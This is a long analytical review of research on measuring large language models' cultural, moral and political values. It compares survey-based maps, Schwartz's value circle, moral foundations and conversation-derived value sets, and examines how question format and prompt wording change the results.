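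One way to make the comparison fairer is to compare a model with individual people. The University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps* describes separate maps of countries and of respondents for each wave of the survey, and a model that gives one set of answers belongs on a map of respondents. The other way is to get something closer to an average from the model. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the probability that a model assigns to an answer in a described situation and converts it to the survey's scale. A probability of 0.7 becomes 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 10, so a model that is only fairly likely to give an answer isn't placed at the extreme.

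### Pictures of countries that change

A model's position on the map is separate from its knowledge of where countries fall on it. Daryani and colleagues studied that knowledge in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each model what share of a country's population would choose each survey answer, so the results can be compared directly with national averages. The study covers 40 countries where the World Values Survey was conducted at least three times between about 1999 and 2023.

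Its coordinates are on a smaller scale than those of Tao and colleagues. Countries fall within about 0.7 units of zero on each axis, and the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models placed it an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. The countries they placed least accurately included Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

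When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the average country. Placing every country at the centre of the map would have given an error of only 0.40. The models' answers for people in general are therefore off-centre, as the GPT models' answers for an average human being seemed to be.

The models were worse at reproducing change over time. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the median share of the movement that a model reproduced ranged from 45% (Claude) to 68% (Qwen). Six countries had reversed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Across four models and six countries, the models produced a sharp turn at least half the size of the real one in four of 24 cases.

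Most countries drifted towards secular and self-expression values over the period, so a model could get the direction right just by moving every country that way. To test this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's steps between survey waves and compared them with the real steps again. Shuffling should worsen the match if a model's steps reflect when a country changed, but it did so reliably only for Gemini.

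The study also reports that the models' pictures of countries are out of date. When the prompt gave no year, the survey wave closest to a model's answer for each country was on average 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini and 7.0 years older for Claude. These figures probably overstate the lag, because a model with a slightly wrong but current picture will sometimes be closest to an older wave and can never be closest to a future one. Picking a wave at random for each country would give an average lag of about 1.2 waves, not far above Claude's 0.97. Naming the year of the latest survey made almost no difference to accuracy, which is better evidence that the models track change over time poorly.

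The arrangement of countries in models' activations may resemble the one in the survey. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the distances between 43 countries in three models' activations with the distances between the same countries' survey answers. Geography explained part of the agreement, but the two sets of distances were still related after controlling for it.

As with the characters that models play, none of this shows where the models' own values fall on the map. A model could describe the whole of Jordan's history correctly and still answer as a typical Finn would when the prompt names no country.

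### What two borrowed axes leave out

Unlike a left–right score, the map separates religion, authority and national pride from trust, tolerance and political participation, which revealed Grok's unusual position. It also compares models with people in about a hundred countries instead of with voters or legislators in a single country.

The map leaves out economics almost completely. The Economist asked models whether people who become very rich usually deserve their success. Grok mostly agreed, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek flatly disagreed. None of the map's ten questions covers this, so these four models could share a position on the map and still differ widely on wealth and taxes.

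Even on the ten questions, the map's two components leave out 61% of the variance in human respondents' answers. For example, trusting other people and signing petitions both count towards self-expression. If the two questions have equal weight, a model that trusts people but would never sign a petition can land on the same point as one that signs petitions but trusts nobody. The share left out could be larger or smaller for models, because the weights come from human data.

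The map can't show how many axes the models have, because the method always gives each respondent two coordinates. Models would appear on a two-dimensional map whether they differed along one line or in ten unrelated ways. Counting their axes would mean analysing the models' answers on their own, and these studies have too few models for that. With ten questions and 25 models, the formula for pure noise predicts that random answers would produce a first component that explains about 27% of the variance. With the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, it would explain about 40%.

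The positions hint at how models differ within the map. Tao and colleagues found that models disagree more on the traditional–secular axis than on the self-expression axis. In the table of ten models, the standard deviations are 2.1 and 1.5 respectively. The two coordinates have a correlation of −0.62, so the more self-expressive models tend to be more traditional. A single diagonal line accounts for 84% of the variance in their positions, and it runs roughly at right angles to the map's path from poor to rich countries.

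If this pattern holds up, models differ mainly along a line that people's averages don't follow, but the evidence is thin. Ten unrelated points with equal spread in every direction would form a pattern at least this elongated about 9% of the time, and three of the ten models belong to the same Qwen family. Nguyen and Ahmad also don't mention a varimax rotation, and without one their axes may point in different directions from the published map's. Rotating the axes would hardly change the 84%, but the labels "traditional" and "self-expressive" might no longer fit.

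## Do other reference structures describe models better?

The cultural map gives every model two coordinates, and a left–right scale gives it one, whether or not those axes suit models. Psychologists have proposed other sets of dimensions for human values, and some researchers have built new ones from text that models wrote. Three tests help in choosing between these candidates, and none so far passes all three. First, models' answers should show the correlations that the structure predicts between its dimensions. Second, different models should score differently on those dimensions. Third, the structure should cover the choices that models face in the work people give them.

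### A circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges ten values, or broad goals, in a circle: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security, which is next to power. Neighbouring values are compatible, while opposite ones conflict. For example, people who seek novelty (stimulation) also tend to prize independence (self-direction) and to care less about obeying rules (conformity). Two contrasts summarise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (concern for others). A later version of the theory divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

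A perfect circle would leave a distinctive pattern in a response matrix. Suppose each respondent favours one direction φ on the circle and gives the value at angle θ a score proportional to cos(θ − φ). If the respondents' directions cover the circle evenly, the correlation between two values depends only on the angle between them:

r = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

With ten values equally spaced around a circle, neighbours correlate at 0.81, values two steps apart at 0.31 and opposites at −1. A component analysis gives exactly two components, each explaining 50% of the variance. Real answers are noisier and their correlations weaker, but the circle can't reduce to one axis as long as some respondents favour each part of it.

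Left and right may correspond to a single diameter of this circle. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told models to answer as people who greatly value one thing, such as power. The models agreed with politically conservative statements more often when the prompt stressed conservation or self-enhancement than when it stressed openness or self-transcendence. If so, a left–right score would miss differences along the perpendicular diameter, such as that between an ambitious pleasure-seeker and a traditional carer.

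### When models reproduce the circle

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested whether models' answers form the circle. Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, answered a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which describes people and asks how much each one resembles the respondent. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts. The researchers correlated the 19 values across the 300 runs and plotted them on a plane, with strongly correlated values close together. They then rotated the plot to match one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

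The misfit between the two plots is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the matched positions. The misfit is 0 for identical plots and averages about 0.92 for two random arrangements of 19 points. The table gives the range across models and two temperature settings.

| What the prompt adds | Misfit to the human plot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
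| A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| A short character sketch the model wrote | 0.22–0.58 |
| One value to emphasise | 0.10–0.23 |

With no added information in the prompt, some models did no better than chance. The 300 runs differed only through random sampling, which left very little variation to correlate, so this result doesn't show that the models' values lack structure. For one model at temperature zero, some values had no variance. With the same plain prompt, GPT-4 ranked following rules first and caring for close others 18th out of 19 values, while people rank following rules 16th and caring for close others first.

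Naming one value, which Rozen and colleagues call a "Value Anchor", gave the best or joint best fit in all but one condition. For example, the researchers might tell the model to answer as a person who is "obeying all rules and laws". The model then gave high scores to the anchored value and its neighbours, and progressively lower scores to values further round the circle. In five of the six models, the scores followed a wave like the cosine in the formula above, with the anchor as the direction φ. Because the researchers had chosen anchors from all round the circle, the correlations necessarily formed a circular pattern.

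The result still shows that models have learned which values go together in people, because the prompt specified only one value and the model had to infer the other 18. But the differences between characters come from the researchers' anchors, just as the differences among simulated voters came from political labels. The circle therefore describes the models' picture of human values.

Newer models give similar results. Yehudai and colleagues prompted seven open models with each of the ten values and scored the match to human data as 100 times one minus the misfit. Scores ranged from 71 to 88, compared with an expected average of about 17 for random arrangements of ten points. Newer models were not reliably better than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 77.2, and Flan-T5-XXL, from 2022, averaged 77.4. About 53% of people have no single dominant value, and representing them with answers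 given without a value prompt raised the average score slightly, from 79.4 for an even mix of prompts to 82.8.

The circle also appears in models' activations. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the direction for a value when a model is instructed to express it with the direction when the model expresses it without instruction. Across the ten values, two components explained 72.5% of the variance in what the two kinds of direction shared, and the values grouped as Schwartz's theory predicts. The differences between the directions showed no circle.

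### A hundred models at the edge of the human range

To see whether the ten values separate models, researchers need answers from many models, given without anchors. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey and compared the models with about 95,000 human respondents. They asked each question in 625 situations that varied in economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy, and converted all the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Each model therefore has an average position and a spread around it, as a country does.

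They measured the distance between a model m and a human group h as

W² = ‖μₘ − μₕ‖² + a term for differences in spread

where μ is a list of ten average scores. The gap between the averages accounted for about 91.9% of the squared distance. In a two-dimensional plot of the scores, most models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human population. Most were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other (0.48).

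This is evidence about position more than structure, because the study doesn't test whether the models' scores form a circle.

Zhang and colleagues describe the models as sharing a narrow core of values, but their figures also show large differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.51 from the human average and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 is 0.54 from it, so the two must be at least 0.97 apart, which is twice the largest distance between two countries. The published distances from the human average have a mean of about 0.95 for closed models and 0.75 for open ones.

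The meaning of the scores is much less certain. The World Values Survey's questions aren't labeled with Schwartz's values, so the researchers had five models, four of which they also tested, vote on which values each question reflects. All five chose stimulation and conformity for the question about how important friends are in the respondent's life. Benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to the respondent, is a much more obvious match.

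Stimulation and conformity are also exact opposites on the circle. A respondent who says friends are very important gets the highest possible score for that question on both, which raises the correlation between two values that should move in opposite directions. If two scores each average k unrelated questions and share s of them, they correlate at s/k. Two opposing values that each draw on 40 questions and share ten would therefore correlate at 0.25 from the overlap alone. Probably not every question is matched this poorly, but the voters were unanimous on this one and still wrong, so their agreement doesn't guarantee a correct match.

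Zhang and colleagues treat a unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but models trained on similar text may make the same errors. Other models can disagree widely about where the same labels apply. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini identified which of Schwartz's ten values, if any, were present in 588 morals that people had drawn from stories. GPT-4o found none in 35.9% of the morals, and Gemini found none in 4.8%.

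The mapping is the same for people and models, so mistakes in it can't create a difference where both give the same answers, but they can mislabel a real difference. Stimulation is the highest-scoring value for half of the 22 models with published profiles. This could reflect a preference for excitement and novelty, or it could partly reflect answers that friends are important.

Some of the distance could also come from how respondents use the answer scale. Psychologists usually subtract each respondent's average rating before comparing values, because some people rate everything highly. Zhang and colleagues average the answers without this step. A respondent who scored 0.3 above average on all ten values would have the same priorities as the average person but would be 0.3 × √10 = 0.95 away, as far as a typical closed model. Nearly a quarter of the human respondents fall into a group with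 low scores on all ten values, which suggests that scale use matters in these data.

Naming the nearest human group can mislead, as naming the nearest country did on the cultural map. Most of the closed models are closest to a group that makes up 10.5% of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. But power is among the top three values of only one of the 22 models, and most of the closed models are further from the human average than that group is.

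### Ranking instead of rating

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 value statements into nine columns of fixed size, from highest to lowest priority. Twelve models ranked the same statements, and the researchers used each model's ranking to sort the statements into the same columns. This method, called a Q-sort, forces respondents to choose between values they might otherwise rate equally highly.

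The researchers then correlated people instead of questions, reversing the usual analysis. They found three typical ways of ordering the statements, which they named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. The first was the best fit for 22 of the 35 people. Model families differed in how closely their structure matched this human one, and a family could match well overall but poorly in one region of Schwartz's circle.

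The human structure comes from differences between 35 people, while each model's structure comes from differences between ten runs of that model. Two models might rank the statements in nearly the same order but get very different scores because their runs vary randomly around that order in different ways. Some models varied so little that the researchers couldn't compute a structure. Correlating the models' average rankings with one another would be a better way to separate models, because it would show how many distinct orderings they have without relying on noise between runs.

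### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with colleagues, traces moral disagreement to a few basic intuitions, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. It predicts that care and fairness correlate, because both protect individuals, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity correlate, because they bind groups. American liberals give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more evenly.

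In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 short scenes from an earlier survey of Americans on a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In most scenes, someone violates one moral foundation. In one about authority, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew.

The correlations across models partly matched the theory. Loyalty, authority and sanctity were strongly correlated with one another, but care and fairness were not, and care correlated with sanctity and authority instead. Kirgis suggests this is because all developers try to prevent toxic output. Alternatively, some models may judge every scene more harshly, which would make scores on all the foundations rise together. With 21 independent models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.43 to be reliably different from zero,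 but these models are not fully independent, since those from the same developer gave similar ratings.

That clustering by developer means the foundations do separate models. In a component analysis, the main difference between models was how severely they rated disloyalty. The second component separated models that put more weight on sanctity from those that put more on fairness and liberty. Kirgis suggests that many loyalty scenes may also involve honesty, which developers train for directly. In one scene, an employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year. A model could rate the joke as harmless because the employee is being candid, not because the model gives loyalty little weight in general.

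On average, models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the American average, in the same liberal direction. The newest models in the study, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now several generations old, so the trend may not have continued.

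As on the cultural map, distance from an average doesn't show that a model's judgements would be unusual for a person. If half of Americans rate a scene 0 and the other half rate it 4, every respondent is two points from the average. Researchers would need to plot individual respondents alongside the models to show that larger models are moving outside the human range.

The foundations overlap with politics by design, because Haidt and colleagues used them to explain why liberals and conservatives disagree. This makes them less of an alternative to a left–right axis than Schwartz's circle is. Their main advantage is that they can distinguish between models that would fall on the same side of that axis, such as one that gives little weight to loyalty and one that gives little weight to sanctity.

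### Values from conversations

Another approach starts with what models write instead of a theory about people. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic analysed users' conversations with its Claude models from one week of February 2025. From a sample of 700,000, they kept the 308,210 in which the response required judgement as well as facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in each response. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that guides a response. For example, advice to someone in the wrong role at work might show "personal agency" if it encourages them to reshape the job. Human reviewers agreed with the lists in 98.8% of the 80 conversations they checked.

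The researchers identified 3,307 distinct values and grouped them into five broad categories: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. Epistemic values concern knowledge and reasoning, such as accuracy or logical coherence. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of the values recorded. The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%).

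This collection covers models' work far better than any questionnaire does, but it isn't a dimensional structure. The researchers grouped the values by the meaning of their names, not by whether they vary together, and similarity in meaning doesn't show how often two values appear in the same conversation. The study also covers only Claude, so it can't show whether these values differ between models from different developers. A Claude model did the labelling, and it may have been quick to identify helpfulness, which its training emphasises.

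### Five factors from models' text

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, went further and looked for correlations. Psychologists have long built theories of personality from the words people use, on the assumption that important differences show up in language. Ye and colleagues applied this idea to text written by models. One model extracted value-laden statements from the text, and another named the values behind them. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers scored 33 models on the remaining values by analysing their free-form responses. Each model answered under 21 prompts, which gave 693 respondents.

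A component analysis produced five factors:

- social responsibility, which includes equity, empathy and teamwork
- risk-taking, which includes boldness and adventure, with stability counting against it
- rule-following, which includes order, prudence and reliability
- self-competence, which includes confidence and achievement
- rationality, which includes objectivity, logic and reliance on evidence

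Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking, so the factors are not independent. Rationality is the clearest addition to Schwartz's list, which does not include sound reasoning as a value. The other four factors are fairly similar to values on the list. Social responsibility is close to universalism, for example, and risk-taking is close to stimulation.

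The 693 respondents are 33 models, each given 21 prompts that anchored it to different values, a technique Rozen and colleagues introduced. Much of the variation could therefore come from the prompts, and the five factors may describe how models play people with different priorities more than how the models themselves differ. Analyzing the 33 models without the prompts would settle this, though with so few respondents the analysis could support fewer factors.

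Ye and colleagues report that their factors fit models better than Schwartz's values do. The comparison uses confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed grouping reproduces the correlations in the data. The table gives two standard measures of fit. On the comparative fit index (CFI), 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. On the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), 0 is perfect and the usual threshold is less than 0.08.

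| Structure | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors from models' text | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Schwartz's four broad groups | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The five factors do best on CFI and worst on RMSEA, and none of the three structures fits well by either measure. The comparison also favours the five factors, because the researchers derived them from half of the same data and dropped values that didn't load clearly on one factor. They assigned the remaining values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of name, so a poor score for Schwartz's structure may partly reflect poor assignment, as with the question about friends.

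The five factors predicted safety best, though the margins of error overlap. Given two models, a classifier based on the factors picked the safer one 87% of the time (±9 points), compared with 81% (±15) for Schwartz's four groups and 74% (±16) for his ten values. The value scores also came from responses to prompts in the same safety benchmark, so some of the classifier's accuracy probably comes from measuring the same behaviour twice. For example, a response that helps with a dangerous request would count as both risk-taking and unsafe.

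### What human surveys leave out

If practical and epistemic values account for more than half of the values expressed in Claude's responses, a survey about religion, authority and pleasure doesn't measure most of them. Huang and colleagues found an equivalent in their collection for each of Schwartz's values, but few of the human frameworks they examined include anything like logical coherence or strategic thinking.

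This gap seems to come more from the setting than from a difference between people and models. Huang and colleagues also recorded the values that users stated in the same conversations, and the ten most common were authenticity, efficiency, clarity, professionalism, directness, thoroughness, clear communication, accuracy, simplicity and precision. Hardly any of these appear on Schwartz's list either. People who ask for help with a report talk about clarity, and the assistant's reply shows it too, but the same people would talk about family or faith in a survey. Schwartz's values fit models' output very well when the task is to state a moral. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, 2.6% or 0.1% of the morals that models wrote fell outside all ten values, depending on which model did the labelling.

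A value's frequency is also a poor guide to its importance. Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in only 3.0% of the conversations, but in those cases values such as harm prevention determine whether someone gets dangerous help. Human moral frameworks cover these conflicts better than they cover routine work. Schwartz's theory, for instance, separates protecting others from obeying rules, and a model that refuses a request might be doing either.

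Better coverage doesn't necessarily add dimensions. Helpfulness, transparency and thoroughness were among the values that varied least from task to task in Claude's responses. If other developers' assistants show these values to the same degree, the values can't distinguish models, however often they appear. Epistemic values may distinguish models better. For example, models might differ in whether they put accuracy ahead of reassurance when a user shares a weak business plan. The rationality factor that Ye and colleagues found suggests that such differences exist, but testing this would require giving many developers' models the same requests and scoring the values in their replies.

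## Does the structure found in questionnaires hold in ordinary use?

Most estimates of the number of dimensions are based on multiple-choice answers, but people usually ask models to do other things, such as draft a speech, compare arguments or help with a decision. In studies of these tasks, some of the differences between models found with questionnaires persist, while others shrink or reverse. These studies provide less evidence about the number of dimensions, because most compare models issue by issue without analysing how the issues correlate.

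### Forced choices and open answers

The objection to multiple-choice tests goes back to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). Ten of the 12 earlier studies it reviewed had pushed models to pick one of the Political Compass's four answers. When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the test without that push, four never picked an option, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one for about a quarter of the 62 propositions. In a sample of 100 responses that didn't pick an option, 63 argued both sides and only 6 refused outright. Instructing models to choose therefore turns many even-handed responses into positions.

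The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in the texts it wrote. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition.

Röttger and colleagues describe the result as a shift towards the libertarian right. For GPT-3.5, 4 of the 6 changes on economic propositions went from left to right, and 11 of the 13 on social propositions went from authoritarian to libertarian. But every change was from agreement to disagreement, so its political direction depends entirely on how the quiz words the proposition. The models may just have agreed more readily when they had a list of options, and differences between models in this tendency could be mistaken for a political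 axis.

Small changes of wording mattered too. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective" moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0, a shift larger than the standard deviation among the 26 models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B both date from 2023. Newer models seem steadier, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models still changed position when they had to write out their reasoning before choosing. It also notes that when scores are averaged over shuffled options, a model that always picks the first option lands near the centre, as does one that guesses.

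The gap between how models answer direct questions and what they write also appears outside party politics. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared eight models' answers to direct questions about gender with the texts they wrote. The answers and the texts differed more than the models differed from each other.

### How the format changes the structure

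*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values, using five models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The assumptions are that answers are stable across formats, that a model's position on a few issues predicts its position on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a particular culture.

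One study tested the stability of models' answers to 180 questions from international surveys by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study also had models judge pairs of job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking models for reasons before they rated the letters changed some preferences considerably, most of all the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks.

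In the second test, which bears most directly on dimensions, models answered as residents of 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by six dimensions of national culture that the psychologist Geert Hofstede proposed. In both the models' answers and the human data, groupings that used only one or two of the dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. This suggests that the six dimensions carry largely separate information, both in people's answers and in models' portrayals of them, rather than that models are unusually incoherent.

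In the third test, models prompted to answer as people from a given country gave answers 6.14 times as far from the national averages as those averages were from one another. With an optimised prompt, the ratio was 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that steering fails, but they compare a single respondent with averages. If differences between countries account for 10% of the variance in answers to a question, a real citizen's answer will typically be √(0.9/0.2), or 2.1, times as far from their own country's average as two countries' averages are from each other. A ratio of 1.94 is therefore unremarkable. The ratio of 6.14 is too large to explain this way. It is also almost too large to be possible, because it implies that the models' answers to a typical question were about 0.7 of the whole scale away from national averages. A mismatch in the direction of some answer scales may have contributed.

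In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, when forced to choose, values lives in some countries above lives in others. In a further experiment, Khan and colleagues offered a neutral option. GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, and the ranking disappeared. It returned when they removed the option. Both results can be accurate, since a forced choice may reveal a slight preference that a neutral option hides. But Mazeika and colleagues also used forced choices to calculate utilities for political policies, so some of the differences in their analysis may be between policies the model would treat as equal if it had a neutral option.

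The format of a questionnaire can change how strongly a model's answers correlate. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* repeatedly gave four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey and treated each conversation as one respondent. It measured the overall strength of the correlations between answers, which was about 1.66 for people. When Mistral wrote a justification before each answer, the figure rose from 1.77 to 2.80. For Qwen 2.5, the same change lowered it from 3.33 to 1.52, so whether its values looked more or less tightly organised than people's depended on whether it had to give reasons.

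In the more realistic format, with written justifications and random sampling, Mistral's average answers differed from Americans' by about as much as those of Western countries differ from one another. But its pattern of correlations differed from the American one more than the patterns of any two human populations in the study differed from each other. The paper concludes that models impose more rigid structures than people have. This is true of several setups, but in two of the eight with random sampling, the correlations were weaker than people's. The design may also strengthen correlations, because each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation and its earlier answers could influence later ones.

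### One answer or the total of many

Two results on reliability seem to conflict because one concerns total scores and the other concerns single answers. Sakhawat and colleagues found that when the wording of the prompt changed, differences between models explained at least 90% of the variance in most political quiz scores, each of which is a total over dozens of questions. Nguyen and Ahmad examined 117 cases, each consisting of one model's answer to one of the cultural map's questions, and found that noise exceeded the differences between models in 49 of them.

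Suppose that noise and lasting differences between models contribute equally to the variance of each answer. That is slightly noisier than Nguyen and Ahmad's median case, where the ratio of noise to signal was 0.87. Averaging k questions divides the variance of independent noise by k. The lasting differences shrink less if a model that is further left on one question tends to be further left on the others. If the models' lasting positions on any two questions correlate at r, then

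share of variance due to models = (1 + (k − 1)r) / (1 + (k − 1)r + 1)

The table gives this share for questionnaires of several lengths. In its reconstruction of the Political Compass, *Navigating the digital spectrum* counts 18 propositions towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social axis. The last column adds an assumed correlation of 0.1 between the noise on any two questions.

| Questions averaged | Positions unrelated (r = 0) | Positions related (r = 0.3) | Positions related, noise partly shared |
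|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 79% | 66% |
| 18 | 50% | 86% | 69% |
| 43 | 50% | 93% | 72% |

If models' lasting positions on different questions correlate at r = 0.3, a total of 43 questions is 93% reliable even when half the variance in each answer is noise, so reliable totals are compatible with noisy answers. If r = 0, the total is no more reliable than a single answer, because averaging shrinks the real differences between models as fast as it shrinks the noise. Reliable totals are therefore mild evidence that models' positions on different questions are correlated. The evidence is only mild because the quizzes may have had less noise to begin with. Sakhawat and colleagues changed a few opening words, while Nguyen and Ahmad also changed the tone of the prompt and the random seed. If the noise had only a ninth of the variance of the lasting differences, a single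 question, and therefore the total, would be 90% reliable even with r = 0.

The last column shows the limit of averaging. A change of tone can push many answers in the same direction, and lengthening the questionnaire doesn't remove that part of the noise. Under these assumptions, the share never exceeds 75%. Such a shared shift would explain why tone has a large effect on Mistral 7B's place on the cultural map.

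High reliability also doesn't guarantee that a questionnaire score predicts what a model writes in ordinary use. A model can get the same score every time, and that score can still depend on the multiple-choice format.

### Writing about Swedish politics

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of political writing in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. Before Sweden's 2026 election, they gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media posts, on each of 107 policy proposals. The tasks came from *IssueBench*, which Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) derived from real users' requests. Each pairing of task and proposal had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models.

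Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each text from +2 (wholly supportive) to −2 (wholly opposed). The researchers averaged the scores from the neutral requests to give each model a position on each proposal. The planned check against human coders was not yet complete.

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. OpenAI's model mostly wrote balanced text, with a neutral majority on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok 4.3 was the least like the others. Its positions correlated with theirs at an average of 0.63, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for the other five models. The largest differences were on migration, crime and gender. On requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored 1.22 and the other models averaged −0.03.

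These profiles partly reflect a tendency to support whatever the request proposes. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal in the neutral form, and the study's example of a neutral request is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, but also 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Grok took the conservative side on both, leaning against the first (−0.46) and supporting the second (1.92), so a habit of agreeing can't explain why it differed from the other models.

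Grok's position here is nearly the reverse of its position on the quizzes. On the Political Compass, Grok 4 was one of the most socially libertarian models, and The Economist found Grok models as socially liberal as the other models on American questions. The versions, languages and issues all differ, so the format is only one possible reason for the reversal. Still, a model's position on a social axis in one setting was a poor guide to its position in another.

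The finding that most models are near the political middle is weaker than it sounds. Chalmers University of Technology, where the study's lead author works, announced it under the title *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, with Grok almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. But the researchers coded each party's position on a proposal as −2, −1, 1 or 2. A neutral text, which scores 0, is therefore 1 or 2 points from every party, and closest on average to the party with the mildest positions. The models' average distances from the parties, 1.45 to 1.92, all fall within that range. After correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

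In the Swedish study, OpenAI's model wrote the most balanced text, but other tests of the same companies' models gave different results. When The Washington Post put political questions to six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Results can depend as much on the questions as on the format. Barmettler found that models agreed most with left-wing parties on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, but looked centrist on questions that Swiss voters had decided in referendums.

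Six models are too few to show how many axes there are, since they can differ along at most five. Grok differs from the others on migration, crime and gender in a way that fits a single conservative–progressive axis, but one unusual model will always produce an axis of some kind. OpenAI's model differs from the rest in a second way, which is how often it takes a side. Multiple-choice tests without a neutral option cannot detect that difference.

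### Asking for advice

Many users ask for advice without mentioning politics. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen because countries disagree strongly about them. The study asked each question in the survey's wording and also as a personal dilemma on the same subject. For example, the dilemma version of the question on whether homosexuality is justifiable was a message from a father whose son had just come out and whose family disagreed about how to respond.

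When asked directly, Claude gave the same answer in every run on 40 of the 47 questions with more than one valid answer. Its answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86) and the Netherlands (0.85), and the United States ranked 14th (0.77). On most questions, its answers fell outside the range of all 90 national averages, as a single respondent's answers easily can.

For the dilemmas, a second copy of the model rated Claude's advice on the survey's scale. Its ratings closely agreed with those of a human coder who rated 40 of the replies. Pourdavood then added a sentence saying that the user was writing from one of 12 countries, including Sweden, Egypt and Bangladesh. The tone of the advice changed somewhat, but the positions it implied did not. Tao and colleagues had found large shifts when they named a country, but they told the model to answer as a person from that country.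 A model may therefore portray Egyptians and Swedes differently but give them the same advice.

The dilemmas probably don't measure quite the same thing as the survey questions. An adviser who disapproves of homosexuality might still tell a father to support his gay son, and the coding would count that advice as approval. Real requests also involve the practical values recorded in *Values in the Wild*.

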